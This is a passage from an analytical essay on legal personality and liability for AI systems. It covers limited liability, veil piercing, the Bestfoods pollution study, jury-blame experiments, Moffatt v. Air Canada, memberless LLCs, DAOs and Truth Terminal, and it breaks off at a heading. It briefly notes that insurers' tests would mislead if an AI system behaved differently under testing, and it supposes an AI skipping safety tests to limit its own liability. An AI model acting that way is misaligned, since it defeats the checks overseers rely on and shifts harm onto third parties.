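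Joint liability, which makes the backer and the AI person each liable for the full amount, has the considerable advantage that a regulator does not have to guess the size of the harm in advance. Hansmann and Kraakman cite New York taxi companies that carried the minimum insurance required by state law, which was often a small fraction of the loss from a serious crash. A minimum set for AI systems could become outdated in the same way, and much faster. But joint liability changes the backer's behaviour only if the backer has enough to lose. In the example, it needs more than £5 million in addition to the AI person's £1 million. If the backer is itself a thinly funded company, the law must extend liability to the people or companies that own it.

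### Should shareholders pay?

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that when any company injures strangers and cannot pay the full damages, each shareholder should owe part of the shortfall in proportion to their holding. Limited liability would still protect shareholders from lenders and suppliers, who can bargain over the risk. If the AI person had 10,000 shares and owed the neighbours £9 million more than it could pay, someone with 100 shares would owe £90,000.

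The proportional rule avoids a serious problem with the rule that applied to early English joint-stock companies, under which each shareholder could be liable for the whole debt. Someone who invested a few hundred pounds might owe millions, and everyone would need to know how rich the other shareholders were. Under a proportional rule, a shareholder's liability doesn't increase when others can't pay.

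Hansmann and Kraakman also looked for evidence that companies could survive without limited liability. England had almost 1,000 joint-stock companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, although limited liability did not become generally available until 1855. California held shareholders liable in proportion to their shares from 1849 until 1931, apparently without crippling its industry. This is good evidence that companies without limited liability can raise money, but little evidence of whether they were more careful, because accidents large enough to bankrupt a public company were rare at the time. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded only that defenders of limited liability now had to justify it.

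The most damaging reply came from Joseph Grundfest, a law professor who argued that the shares of dangerous companies would move to people from whom nobody could collect. Foreign investors could hold them beyond the reach of American courts, and small shareholders would owe too little to be worth suing. Companies could also raise money through securities that behave like shares under another name. In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* (1992), Hansmann and Kraakman answered with additions that made their simple rule much more complicated. They argued that courts could treat such securities as shares and that federal law could make reluctant shareholders pay the costs of collection. To deal with foreign investors, they suggested that at least 60 per cent of the shareholders in risky industries should be people or institutions whom American courts could reach, a figure they described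 as arbitrary.

A narrower version, proposed in *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026), avoids much of this. It builds on an earlier proposal by the law professor Nina Mendelson and would make only those who control a company liable for its wrongs. Ordinary investors would keep their protection, and victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. Liability would fall on whoever was in control when the wrongful act took place, so a controller could not escape it by selling the company before the damage appeared. Controllers anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts, and anyone who left a judgment unpaid could not do business in the United States.

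Usmani drew a similar distinction from Islamic law. He would have kept limited liability for passive shareholders but not for those who actively run a private company. This distinction suits AI systems well, because a developer that decides how to train and release a system is easy to distinguish from a pension fund with shares in the developer. Holding controllers liable would not help when the controller cannot be identified or has no money. The compulsory insurance that the European Parliament suggested in 2017 would be more useful in those cases.

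### Where hazardous work goes

The theory predicts that firms will move dangerous work into companies with few assets. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and waste companies put hazardous activities into separate subsidiaries, and that some openly said they did so to contain liability. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. These are plain statements of motive, but they do not establish whether the new arrangements led to more accidents.

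Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied harms that take years to appear, such as diseases caused by exposure at work. The delay gives a firm time to hand the dangerous task to a separate small company, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. In the United States, shareholders can generally be sued over a company's debts for only three to five years after it dissolves. Ringleb and Wiggins compared how often small firms formed in more and less hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, which included the expansion of liability in the early 1970s. The rate rose noticeably in hazardous industries compared with the general trend.

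The main weakness of this evidence is that it counts firms without showing why their founders set them up. Small firms might have multiplied in hazardous industries for other reasons, such as larger companies contracting out more services. Ringleb and Wiggins also did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries rather than independent. Hansmann and Kraakman nevertheless cited the study for the claim that a very large proportion of these firms were formed mainly to avoid liability, which is more than a change in the rate of formation can support.

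In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) later compared American states, which had adopted strict liability for pollution at different times and in different forms. They found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases, once they allowed for the possibility that states with more pollution were more likely to adopt it. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they had less to lose, but their number had not necessarily grown. So liability does seem to make polluters more careful on the whole, though they may escape it through existing small firms as much as through new ones.

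The American hazardous waste industry provides some evidence on the remedies. In the 1970s it consisted largely of small firms with very little capital. A 1976 statute required firms to hold minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 statute extended liability to owners and operators, which courts sometimes took to include parent companies, lenders and customers. Hansmann and Kraakman report that the industry then shifted to fewer, larger and better-funded firms. Because both laws applied to the same industry within a few years, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Some firms also kept using subsidiaries in the hope that parent companies might still escape liability.

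### Factories after *Bestfoods*

The best measurement of how limited liability affects behaviour comes from a Supreme Court ruling on the 1980 statute known as Superfund. The statute makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up, but it did not specify when a parent company counted as the operator of its subsidiary's factory, and federal appeals courts disagreed. In seven of the eleven regional circuits, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some of them, merely had the power to do so. In the other four, a victim of the subsidiary's insolvency, usually the government, had to pierce the corporate veil to hold the parent liable. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent was liable only if a court could pierce the veil or if the parent had itself operated the factory. The ruling therefore gave more protection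 to parents of factories in the seven circuits and changed little for those in the other four.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) compares the two groups of factories from 1994 to 2003. The data cover 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 factories each, and include how much of each toxic chemical every factory reported releasing. Akey and Appel could compare factories that had the same parent and used the same chemicals but were in different circuits, so a change in the parent's general strategy or in the market for a chemical would not explain a difference between them.

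After the ruling, factories whose parents had gained protection released about 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground, relative to the other group. The increase was about 17 per cent for factories with publicly traded parents. Factories without a parent company, whose liability the ruling could not have changed, showed no increase. This makes a regional boom or a change in local attitudes to pollution a less likely explanation, since either would probably have affected those factories too.

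The factories' output and employment did not change measurably, but improvements to production processes that would have reduced pollution became 15 to 17 per cent less common. This matches the backer who skips the £60,000 of tests rather than one who opens more chemical stores. The rise in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about a quarter, from a low base of 4.3 per cent, but Akey and Appel could not detect a rise in closures.

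Investors seem to have noticed. Around the Supreme Court hearing in March 1998, shares in parent companies with many affected factories gained roughly 1 per cent more than those of other parents. Nothing similar happened when the court announced its decision in June, perhaps because the judges' questions had already made the outcome clear.

These results have limits. The factories reported their own releases, and about 85 per cent of the observations recorded no ground pollution, so the percentages depend partly on how Akey and Appel handled the zeros. The study also compares only eleven circuits, although the result held when they left out any one of them. The effect was smaller than in the example, where the backer abandons all precautions, because other environmental laws still applied and real firms adjust by degrees. But the study isolates a change in parent liability and finds the effect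 that Shavell predicted, with a plausible explanation of how it came about.

The total cost of limited liability is much harder to estimate. LoPucki cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Simkovic that American business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to third parties in 2017, about a fifth of national income. Some of that harm would remain even if every shareholder were fully liable, because businesses cause a good deal of damage that no court would make them pay for.

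### What court decisions can measure

Victims can already ask a court to pierce the veil, and Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, thinks existing law generally deals well enough with owners who arrange to have nothing worth taking. LoPucki disagrees. He points out that no general American law requires a company to hold a minimum of capital or insurance, and that too little capital is not enough on its own for a court to pierce the veil. Macey and Mitts (2014) studied the decided cases and support him on the second point, finding that inadequate capital "rarely, if ever" provided an independent basis for piercing. They think courts pierce the veil mainly to enforce a statute, to stop owners obtaining credit by misrepresentation, or to keep a bankruptcy orderly. The neighbours of the chemical store might struggle to fit their claim into any of these categories.

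Researchers have often counted how many veil-piercing claims succeed. Barnard and Oh, in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (2026), used language models to classify the court opinions and concluded that the conventional wisdom about the doctrine was largely sound. Such work can show how judges reason, but the success rate is very weak evidence of whether the threat of piercing makes owners careful.

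The reason is that most disputes never reach a judge. Suppose 1,000 people suffer losses that a thinly funded company cannot pay. Lawyers tell 920 of them that they have no case, 50 settle with the owner, and 30 go to judgment, of whom 10 win. The success rate in court is one in three, although only 1 per cent of the victims won there. Now suppose judges become much more willing to pierce the veil. Owners settle the strong claims, perhaps 150, and lawyers bring weaker ones they would previously have refused. Of the 45 that go to judgment, 15 win. The success rate is still one in three, but more than twice as many victims recover something, and owners have much more reason to be careful. The *Bestfoods* study avoids this problem because it measures what factories did, including the great majority that nobody sued.

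### From subsidiaries to AI systems

An AI person with a single corporate backer would be much like the subsidiaries in these studies. The backer would choose the model, pay for the testing and decide when to release the model. The backer's managers would have the same reasons as a chemical company's to spend less on reducing risks that others bear. The evidence therefore applies well to these decisions.

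It carries over less well to precautions that the AI system itself takes. Managers ran the factories, and they worried about their careers and reputations as well as the company's assets. *How to Count AIs* predicts that AI systems that run companies will respond rationally to liability, because the company would own the computing power they need to pursue their goals. That may be right, but responding rationally to liability is what causes the judgment-proof problem. If the system at the chemical store could lose only £1 million, it would make the same calculation as the backer and skip the tests.

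If a court would close the system down after a leak, the system would lose its future earnings as well as the money in its account. If it valued those earnings at £5.5 million, its total stake would be £6.5 million and the tests would be worth paying for. Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on a similar incentive to keep the peace. This incentive fails if the system's goals do not depend on its staying in business, or if the system or its backer can start again as a new legal person. A parent company can already do this by taking a subsidiary's profits out as dividends, letting it fail and forming another to run the same risk.

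Liability can matter even when the backer cannot prevent an accident once the system is operating, because it affects whether the backer uses the system at all. Suppose no test could reduce the chance of a leak below 2 per cent. A fully liable backer would open the store only if it earned more than £200,000 a year, while a backer with £1 million at stake would open it if it earned more than £20,000.

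Shavell's last resort, criminal punishment, applies mainly to people. The fear of prison may make a manager careful even when the company has no money. An AI system cannot go to prison, so the threat of prison would have to apply to the humans who set it up. A law that treated the system as the only wrongdoer would remove that threat.

AI systems could make liability insurance easier to use as a remedy. An insurer cannot watch every shift at a factory, but it could examine a system's logs and run a copy through thousands of tests before setting a premium. If the results were reliable, the insurer could match the premium to the system's level of care more accurately than it can for most human businesses. The results would be misleading if the system behaved differently during testing.

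The greater difficulty is that copies of the same system may fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each use one model, and each faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing £10 million of harm. If their accidents are independent, an insurer that charges each firm £100,000 collects £100 million a year and pays out about that much in a typical year. If they all fail for the same reason, it pays nothing in most years and £10 billion about once in a hundred years. The average yearly payout is the same, but an ordinary insurer could not survive the bad year.

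Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, treat the availability of insurance as one factor in how much liability it is reasonable to impose. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks who can reduce the risk that remains after reasonable precautions and who can insure it. He would not make AI financial advisers pay for every loss, because a market crash hits all their clients at once and no adviser can prevent it. But when a shared software fault causes a leak, the developer may be able to fix the fault in every copy. That is a strong reason to hold the developer liable along with the firm that used the system, even if no insurer will cover the whole amount.

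## Experiments and surveys on blaming AI systems

If jurors put part of the fault on an AI system, they may put less on the company that released it. Making the system a legal person might encourage jurors to shift blame this way, even if the law left the company as liable as before. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by changing how a story describes an AI system and asking people whom they blame.

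### A wish to punish, and nothing to take

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) studied public reactions to the kind of legal status the European Parliament had suggested. They recruited 3,315 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each read a short story, set in medicine or war, in which a person, an AI program or a robot committed an offence. The story called the offender either "completely autonomous" or "supervised by a human". Participants rated how responsible the offender was and how much punishment it deserved, each on a scale from 0 to 3, and did the same for its manufacturer, its supervisor and others connected with it.

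Participants' punishment ratings averaged 1.42 for the AI programs and robots and 2.41 for human offenders. Before reading the story, the same participants had doubted that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They had also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96). So they wanted to hold a machine to account while denying it the means to pay, much the same gap as in Parliament's resolution.

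Calling the offender autonomous raised its responsibility and punishment ratings, but the effect was small (a partial eta squared of 0.01, or about 1 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained). The supervisor of an autonomous machine received less blame than the supervisor of a supervised one, while the manufacturer and the other associates received more. The description therefore shifted blame from the supervisor towards the companies, the reverse of what Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared.

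*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public desire to punish AI, raises the possibility of a "satisfaction gap". If the law punishes a developer, a victim who blames the machine may feel that the wrong party was punished. That may be a real harm, but a victim with a hospital bill would be worse off with a satisfying judgment against a machine that has no money to pay it.

### When the AI chooses the method

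Current AI agents can choose how to carry out a request, which gives people a better reason to blame them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on this with British and American participants recruited through Prolific. Participants read stories in which an AI system or a person hacked into bank accounts. They rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame the user and the AI fully at the same time. The table gives the average ratings from two of the experiments, in which 52 to 80 people read each version.

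| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |
| As in the second row, but the story split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

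The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method. Most of that drop is probably justified, because ordering a theft is worse than asking for money. The user received about 21 points less blame in the last row than in the second, which is harder to justify because the user did the same thing in both. The apparent reason is that the story named two machines instead of one. Different people took part in the two experiments, so some of the gap may come from the samples. Still, the gap suggests that a defendant could gain by describing its product as a chain of separate agents.

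Another experiment added the developer. When the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, participants' blame of the developer averaged 78. When the developer had skipped the tests, participants rated it about as much a cause of the loss as the AI. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. These results are encouraging for anyone who worries that blaming an AI lets its developer off. But the two versions differed in both the developer's conduct and the AI's independence, so the experiment cannot show whether a more independent AI would reduce blame for a developer whose conduct stayed the same.

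Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. The person's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the same position. People seem to blame a machine less than a human for the same choice, and other people won't necessarily be blamed more to make up the difference.

### Blame that the AI cannot hold

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, come closest to testing legal status. They asked 199 Americans recruited through Prolific to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer, the company that put it into service. The researchers then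 told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. Three of them gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15 per cent in different ways. The table converts their answers into dollars for a loss of $100,000, with each defendant paying only its own share. The first row instead assumes that the AI system was a legal person with no assets.

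| | Deployer pays | User pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system is a person with no assets | $40,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 |
| First juror, AI excluded | $55,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Second juror, AI excluded | $47,000 | $41,000 | $12,000 |
| Third juror, AI excluded | $30,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 |

With the first two jurors, the deployer would pay more because the AI was not a person. With the third, it would pay $10,000 less, and the victim would do no better than with a defendant with no assets. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 sets of answers, and in 71 of these (73 per cent) the deployer did not take on all of the AI's share. Much of this was rescaling, as with the second juror. But in 26 of the 95 cases where rescaling was possible (27 per cent), jurors gave the victim or the user a larger share than rescaling would explain.

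Refusing personality to AI systems therefore does not ensure that their deployers are held responsible for them. The law needs a rule for assigning the AI system's share of fault. Nguyen and colleagues point out that American law already adds an employee's share of fault to the employer's, and treating an AI system the same way would produce the first juror's result every time. They themselves propose joint liability for careless deployers and users. Under that rule, the victim in the table's first row could collect $90,000 from the deployer. Joint liability would not help the third juror's victim, who lost $15,000 because the juror assigned that share of fault to the victim.

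In a final round, the researchers taught some jurors a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payment, and an on-screen calculator showed the result. Only 10 of 258 sets of answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned gentler rules, so jurors rarely adjusted their findings to reach a payment they liked. However, the calculator did not show whether anyone could afford to pay, and an AI person's lack of money is the fact most likely to change a juror's mind.

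Some of the change in how jurors divided the fault may come from thinking about the case again. Every juror went through the first two rounds in the same order, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time without hearing about legal status.

### Does seeming to have a mind matter?

Legal personality might also lead people to imagine that an AI system has a mind. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who perceived a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. This is consistent with the idea that a lifelike product protects its operator from blame.

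Other results suggest that people can blame an AI system without believing it has a mind. Lima's participants rated the awareness of AI programs and robots at only 0.54 out of 3, yet still wanted to punish them. Nguyen and colleagues found very weak correlations between how much fault jurors assigned to an AI system and how far they thought AI could plan (0.12) or feel (0.11). Neither correlation was clearly different from zero. But the questions about planning and feeling covered the AI systems that jurors use in daily life, not the ones in the stories, and two-thirds of the jurors thought those systems could not feel at all. With so little variation, a stronger link would have been hard to detect.

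### Support for AI personality

Surveys on legal status mostly measure whether people think AI systems deserve protection. For *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) surveyed 1,061 American adults about hypothetical AI that could feel pleasure and pain. Respondents judged which of nine groups included "at least some 'persons'" whose interests the law should protect, and which should have "the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases". About 33 per cent accepted or leaned towards personhood for sentient AI, and 35 per cent towards standing, the lowest figures for any group. Both figures were 48 per cent for non-human animals.

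Only 54 per cent said that corporations were persons, although the law treats every corporation as one. Many respondents were evidently using the word in its everyday sense, so the 33 per cent may reflect views on whether a sentient AI would be like a human being more than views on whether it should own property or pay damages. The question about lawsuits is clearer, but it covers only the right to sue, not whether an AI system should be a defendant or whether its owner should then be free of liability.

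Law professors' support for giving AI legal status depends on the question they are asked. Martínez and Winter report a survey of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools, in which just over 6 per cent thought that some AI systems counted as persons under the law. In another survey, of 500 professors across the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving standing to sentient AI. The professors in the second survey were asked to assume sentience and to consider only standing, which is a much smaller step than recognising AI systems as legal persons.

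Public sympathy has since declined. In a November 2026 survey of 1,344 American adults, 64 per cent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, down from 75 per cent in 2021 (Sentience Institute, *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare*, 2026). Support for welfare standards fell from 59 to 51 per cent. Support for legal rights was already only 38 per cent in 2023, as Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*.

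One recent poll does address liability. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 1,004 likely American voters chose between pairs of statements in February 2026. Seventy-two per cent preferred a statement that the people and companies who build AI must be responsible for its harms, and that AI is no excuse for avoiding blame. Fifteen per cent preferred the alternative, which would have limited accountability to "real negligence and fraud". The institute's summary of the results, *New Poll* (2026), reports that 71 per cent agreed that AI must not act as a liability shield for those who deploy it.

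The wording favoured these answers, and the Future of Life Institute supports a declaration that opposes AI personhood. Another of its questions offered a choice between a case for light regulation and a statement that combined the claim that AI systems "should not get legal rights like people" with strong rights over personal data and protection from manipulation. The combined statement won 73 per cent. Someone who wanted both legal rights for AI and the right to delete their own data would have had to choose between them, so the result does not show how many people oppose AI personality.

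### From stories to verdicts

Participants in these experiments read a paragraph online and answer alone, whereas jurors hear witnesses and lawyers on both sides and have to agree with one another. Participants are also told facts that a court would have to establish, such as whether the AI chose the method itself. None of the experiments included a lawyer paid to argue that the machine was to blame, although a company has a reason to make that argument, as Air Canada did, unsuccessfully, over its chatbot.

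The samples are also narrow, since most participants were American and several of the studies relied on Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares how 1,510 people from Prolific and a more representative sample of 1,099 Americans answered the same questions in late 2024. The two groups differed on 82 per cent of the questions. The Prolific group expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it, and 64 per cent of its members had conversed with an AI system, against 29 per cent of the other group. Differences in age, income, politics and experience of AI explained little of the gap, so researchers cannot easily correct for it. This is less of a problem for experiments that compare two versions of a story within one sample than for polls, though the size of an effect may still differ in the wider population.

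### An experiment on the shield itself

A direct test would change only the AI system's legal status and keep the harm, the conduct and the money the same. It could use the case of the delivery robot that injured a cyclist. The cyclist has lost £300,000, the operator skipped a safety check, and an account holds £20,000 for accident claims. Every participant reads that the operator must pay for damage caused by its own carelessness. In the first version, the operator owns the robot and the account. In the second, the robot is a legal person that owns the account, and the cyclist can sue both the robot and the operator. In the third, an ordinary subsidiary company owns the robot and the account. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether any effect comes from the AI's legal personality or just from adding another defendant.

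Participants would say how much the operator should pay, then answer again after learning that only the operator has more than £20,000. Half the stories in each version could call the robot autonomous, to separate the effect of that word from the effect of legal status. Other participants could take the role of the cyclist and say whom they would claim from first and how much they would accept to settle.

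The test would need more people than most of the existing experiments. If awards against the operator have a standard deviation of £100,000, researchers would need about 390 participants per version, or nearly 1,200 for all three, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a £20,000 fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 64 per group, the number Carro and Lagnado calculated, they could reliably detect only a fall of about £50,000 or more.

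If participants awarded less against the operator in the second version than in the first, the status would be making them hold the operator less responsible, although the law had given the operator no protection. They might instead suspect the operator of hiding behind its robot and make the operator pay more, which would fit the answers to the February poll. Judges should take the test too, because they decide almost every injury claim without a jury in England and many other countries.

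## AI systems and ownerless organisations in courts and statutes

The best-known case in which a company disclaimed its own software concerned a bereavement fare on Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on the airline's website. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's policy, which allowed no claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused the refund, though one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

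In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the claim, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

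The words "separate legal entity" were Rivers's, although people often cite the case as one in which a company claimed legal personality for its software. The airline never developed the argument. An employee presented its case, and Daly (2024) notes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among private-law scholars, that parties before this tribunal generally appear without lawyers. Another scholar in the exchange wondered whether the airline was thinking of decisions that a search engine is not responsible for defamatory results. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and binds no higher court.

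Air Canada's suggestion would have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal person. An airline's call-centre clerk is a legal person, and the airline still has to pay when the clerk carelessly misleads a customer. Employers are liable for their staff because the staff are doing the employer's work, and a chatbot that answers customers' questions is doing the same work. To escape liability, Air Canada would have needed a further rule that a chatbot's liability replaces its operator's.

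### Blaming the software or the user

In a 1984 case about baseball pitching machines, an American appeals court remarked that "robots cannot be sued". Alexander and colleagues found that, by 2025, every court and legislature that had ruled on the matter still treated AI systems as objects. The companies in three later American cases did not ask courts to treat them differently. They either disputed that a chatbot's words were the company's own or said the user was responsible.

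In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida alleged that a company's chatbots had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. The company replied that users have a constitutional right to receive what a chatbot produces, which, as Alexander and colleagues note, let it invoke free speech without settling who was speaking. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the main claims because the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has ruled on the point.

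OpenAI had more success against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. It argued early on that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on ordinary grounds that did not depend on treating ChatGPT as the speaker. The journalist who received the output had not believed it, and Walters could show neither negligence nor loss.

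*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone, and Tesla blamed him. In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla, which left Tesla with about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Autopilot was not a party, so the jurors could not assign it a share of the fault. If they could have, and had moved 15 of Tesla's 33 percentage points to a system with no money, Tesla's part of the compensation would have fallen to about $23 million.

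Under present law, a company has more reason to blame the user than the machine, because only the user can be at fault. That may explain why none of the three companies tried the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if its system could be a defendant.

### A company with nobody in it

An AI system might gain the use of legal personality without any new law. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), by the American law professor Shawn Bayern, sets out a method that uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs almost entirely by private agreement.

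Suppose Maya registers an LLC, puts in $50,000, and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular trading program decides. She then withdraws as its only member. The company still exists, owns the money and can make contracts, but no human is left to overrule the program. The program owns nothing and is not a legal person. The company is a legal person, and the agreement binds it to the program's decisions much as a waqf's deed binds its manager to the founder's wishes. Unlike Maya's company, though, a waqf has a living manager and a judge who supervises him.

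If the program then causes a stranger $200,000 of damage, the stranger can sue the company but collect at most $50,000. Veil piercing is little help because the company no longer has a member to hold liable. Maya would be liable for any carelessness in starting the program, but the stranger would have to find her and prove it.

LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies run by software would suit criminals, because punishment would not deter the companies and they could move between legal forms and jurisdictions. He doubted that any one American state would stop them, since states compete for the fees that companies pay to register. He now wants controlling shareholders to be held responsible for their companies' wrongs.

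The main objection is that the statutes were written for companies that have members. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this rule because the act does not list it among the mandatory ones. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that courts would not read the statutes so generously. Under Delaware's act, the company must wind up unless the last member's representative acts within 90 days to continue it. Bayern also proposes getting around such rules with two LLCs that are each other's only member. Ordinary corporations are harder to leave without people, since Delaware requires every director to be human and the United Kingdom requires at least one human director.

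Scherer seems right about what a judge would do, because a legislature that sets a deadline for finding a new member presumably wants the company to have one. But a judge has to hear about the company first. Delaware's registration form does not require the members' names, so the registrar could not tell that Maya had left. Since March 2025 the federal government has also exempted American companies from reporting their real owners. A bank would be a more likely obstacle, because it has to identify the people behind an account, but a company that dealt only in cryptocurrency might not need one.

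Alexander and colleagues hold that a fictional person is an arrangement of duties among existing people. If they are right, a more basic objection to a company with nobody in it is that no one bears those duties, even though the company has a registration number and some money. No court appears to have ruled on such a company yet.

### Organisations run by token holders

Blockchain organisations are the nearest thing to a real test. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) control the funds, and token holders vote on what the programs should do. Many DAOs have never registered as a legal entity, and their founders sometimes hoped that this would leave regulators and claimants with nobody to pursue.

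In August 2021, the founders of bZeroX, a company that ran software for borrowing and trading cryptocurrency, handed control of the software to token holders in what became the Ooki DAO. One founder told the community that when regulators asked them to comply, they would be unable to do anything. In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, fined the company and its founders $250,000 and sued the DAO. It delivered the court papers by posting them in the help chat box on the DAO's website and in its online forum.

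In June 2023 a federal court in California held that Ooki DAO, which nobody appeared to defend, was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, and ordered it to pay $643,542, stop trading and close its website. No legislature had made the DAO a juristic person, but the Act's definition of a person includes associations, and the court found that the token holders had formed one. As with a ship, this status allowed the DAO to be sued but did little else for it.

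In its order against the founders, the commission also reasoned that token holders who voted were members of an unincorporated association run for profit, and that such members are personally liable for its debts. One commissioner dissented, objecting that the theory had no basis in the Act and would discourage people from voting.

A second Californian ruling extended the same risk to professional investors. Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens of Lido, a DAO that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards, and claimed that the sale had been unlawful. In November 2024 a judge held that Samuels had plausibly described Lido as a general partnership, the default form for people who run a business together for profit without registering it. Three investment firms that had allegedly helped run Lido could therefore be liable as partners. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth firm because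 Samuels had not alleged enough about its role. The ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, so Samuels still had to prove that the three firms were involved.

Suppose a DAO has $1 million and owes $10 million, and one member holds 0.1 per cent of the tokens. If the DAO is a general partnership, a creditor could pursue that member for the whole $9 million shortfall, leaving the member to recover the other members' portions from them. Under the proportional rule that Hansmann and Kraakman proposed for shareholders, the member would owe $9,000. In a limited liability company, the member would owe nothing.

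Wyoming offered DAOs the last of these in 2021, when it became the first American state to let them register as a kind of LLC. As first passed, the statute let a DAO choose whether its members or an algorithm would manage it. It set conditions that Bayern's empty company would lack. The articles had to identify the programs that ran the DAO, a DAO managed by an algorithm had to use programs that people could update, and a DAO that approved no proposal and took no action for a year would dissolve. Each DAO also needed a registered agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers.

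The registered DAO has limited liability and the unregistered one does not, the reverse of what bZeroX's founders expected from staying outside the law. When a group had no recognised legal form, judges gave it the one with the harshest liability. This is reassuring where an AI system has people behind it, because a court can look for whoever controls the system and takes the profit, but less so where there are no such people. A court could declare an abandoned agent an association, but the association would have no members, and a judgment could recover only what was in the agent's wallet.

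### Money held for an AI agent

At least one AI system with a following already has money associated with it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, had connected to a social media account. The bot's posts later helped make a joke cryptocurrency valuable, which made its own holdings worth millions of dollars on paper. Ayrey has said that a non-profit, the Truth Collective, will hold the bot's assets until the law allows the bot to own them.

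This is legally conventional. The organisation would own the wallet and people would run the organisation, as shebaits run a temple's land. Anyone who lost money because of the bot's posts could sue both. The arrangement would protect the bot's wallet from Ayrey's personal creditors, but it would protect the bot from Ayrey only if someone independent could object to withdrawals. *How to Count AIs* proposes A-corps, in which a human owns a company that deploys agents, and these would need little more law.

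### The states that refuse

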